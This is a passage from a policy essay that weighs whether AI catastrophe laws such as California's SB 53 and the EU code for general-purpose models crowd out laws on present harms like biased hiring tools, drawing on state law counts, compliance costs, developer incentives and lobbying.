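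Governors of both parties proposed a different division on 22 November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. They want the federal government to handle national and international risks while states protect consumers, workers and children. This resembles the twin-peaks model, with the two goals assigned to different levels of government. It would work well in states that pass such protections but would not help a job applicant in a state without them.

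### Other explanations for the retreat

The number of state AI laws is evidence that catastrophe laws don't displace laws on present harms. In the year before SB 53 passed, 38 states enacted more than 100 AI laws, most of them on consumer protection and bias, according to Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 out of 1,134 bills. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto. But these counts give a narrow labelling rule the same weight as a ban on biased hiring tools, and nobody knows how many more laws states would have passed if no one had worried about catastrophe.

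Cost better explains the difference between the two kinds of law. Suppose a frontier law costs each of ten developers $5 million a year, or $50 million in total, and a law on automated hiring costs each of 100,000 employers $2,000, or $200 million in total. Each developer pays far more than each employer, but the employers have staff and customers in every legislator's district. The EU's choice also fits this explanation, since the stricter rules for general-purpose models affect perhaps 5 to 15 companies and the high-risk rules affect many thousands.

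Some large developers also have reasons to want a frontier law. Anthropic told California's legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading companies already did, and would stop competitive pressure from eroding their safety programmes. An employer that doesn't test its hiring software would not benefit in this way from a law requiring such tests.

Lobbying alone is a weaker explanation, because business groups fought both kinds of bill and won concessions on both. They got lawmakers to remove audits and protection for contractors from SB 53, and hiring from the workplace law. Federal pressure has also affected both kinds, though Colorado's act faced a Justice Department lawsuit as well as public criticism.

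Work on catastrophe laws could still displace work on present harms less directly, by taking up the limited time of legislators, officials and experts. The experts who spent months writing the EU's code for the largest models might otherwise have worked on standards for hiring tools. No study appears to have measured this effect, but researchers could compare committee hearings, agency staffing and foundation grants before and after concern about catastrophe grew.

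The drafters of the EU code relied partly on the rest of the AI Act to deal with discrimination, and a year after they finished, the EU postponed the Act's duties on hiring tools. There is no sign that the code caused the delay. But both sets of rules belong to the kind of comprehensive law that Tokson and colleagues recommend, and the EU still postponed the set that rejected job applicants need.
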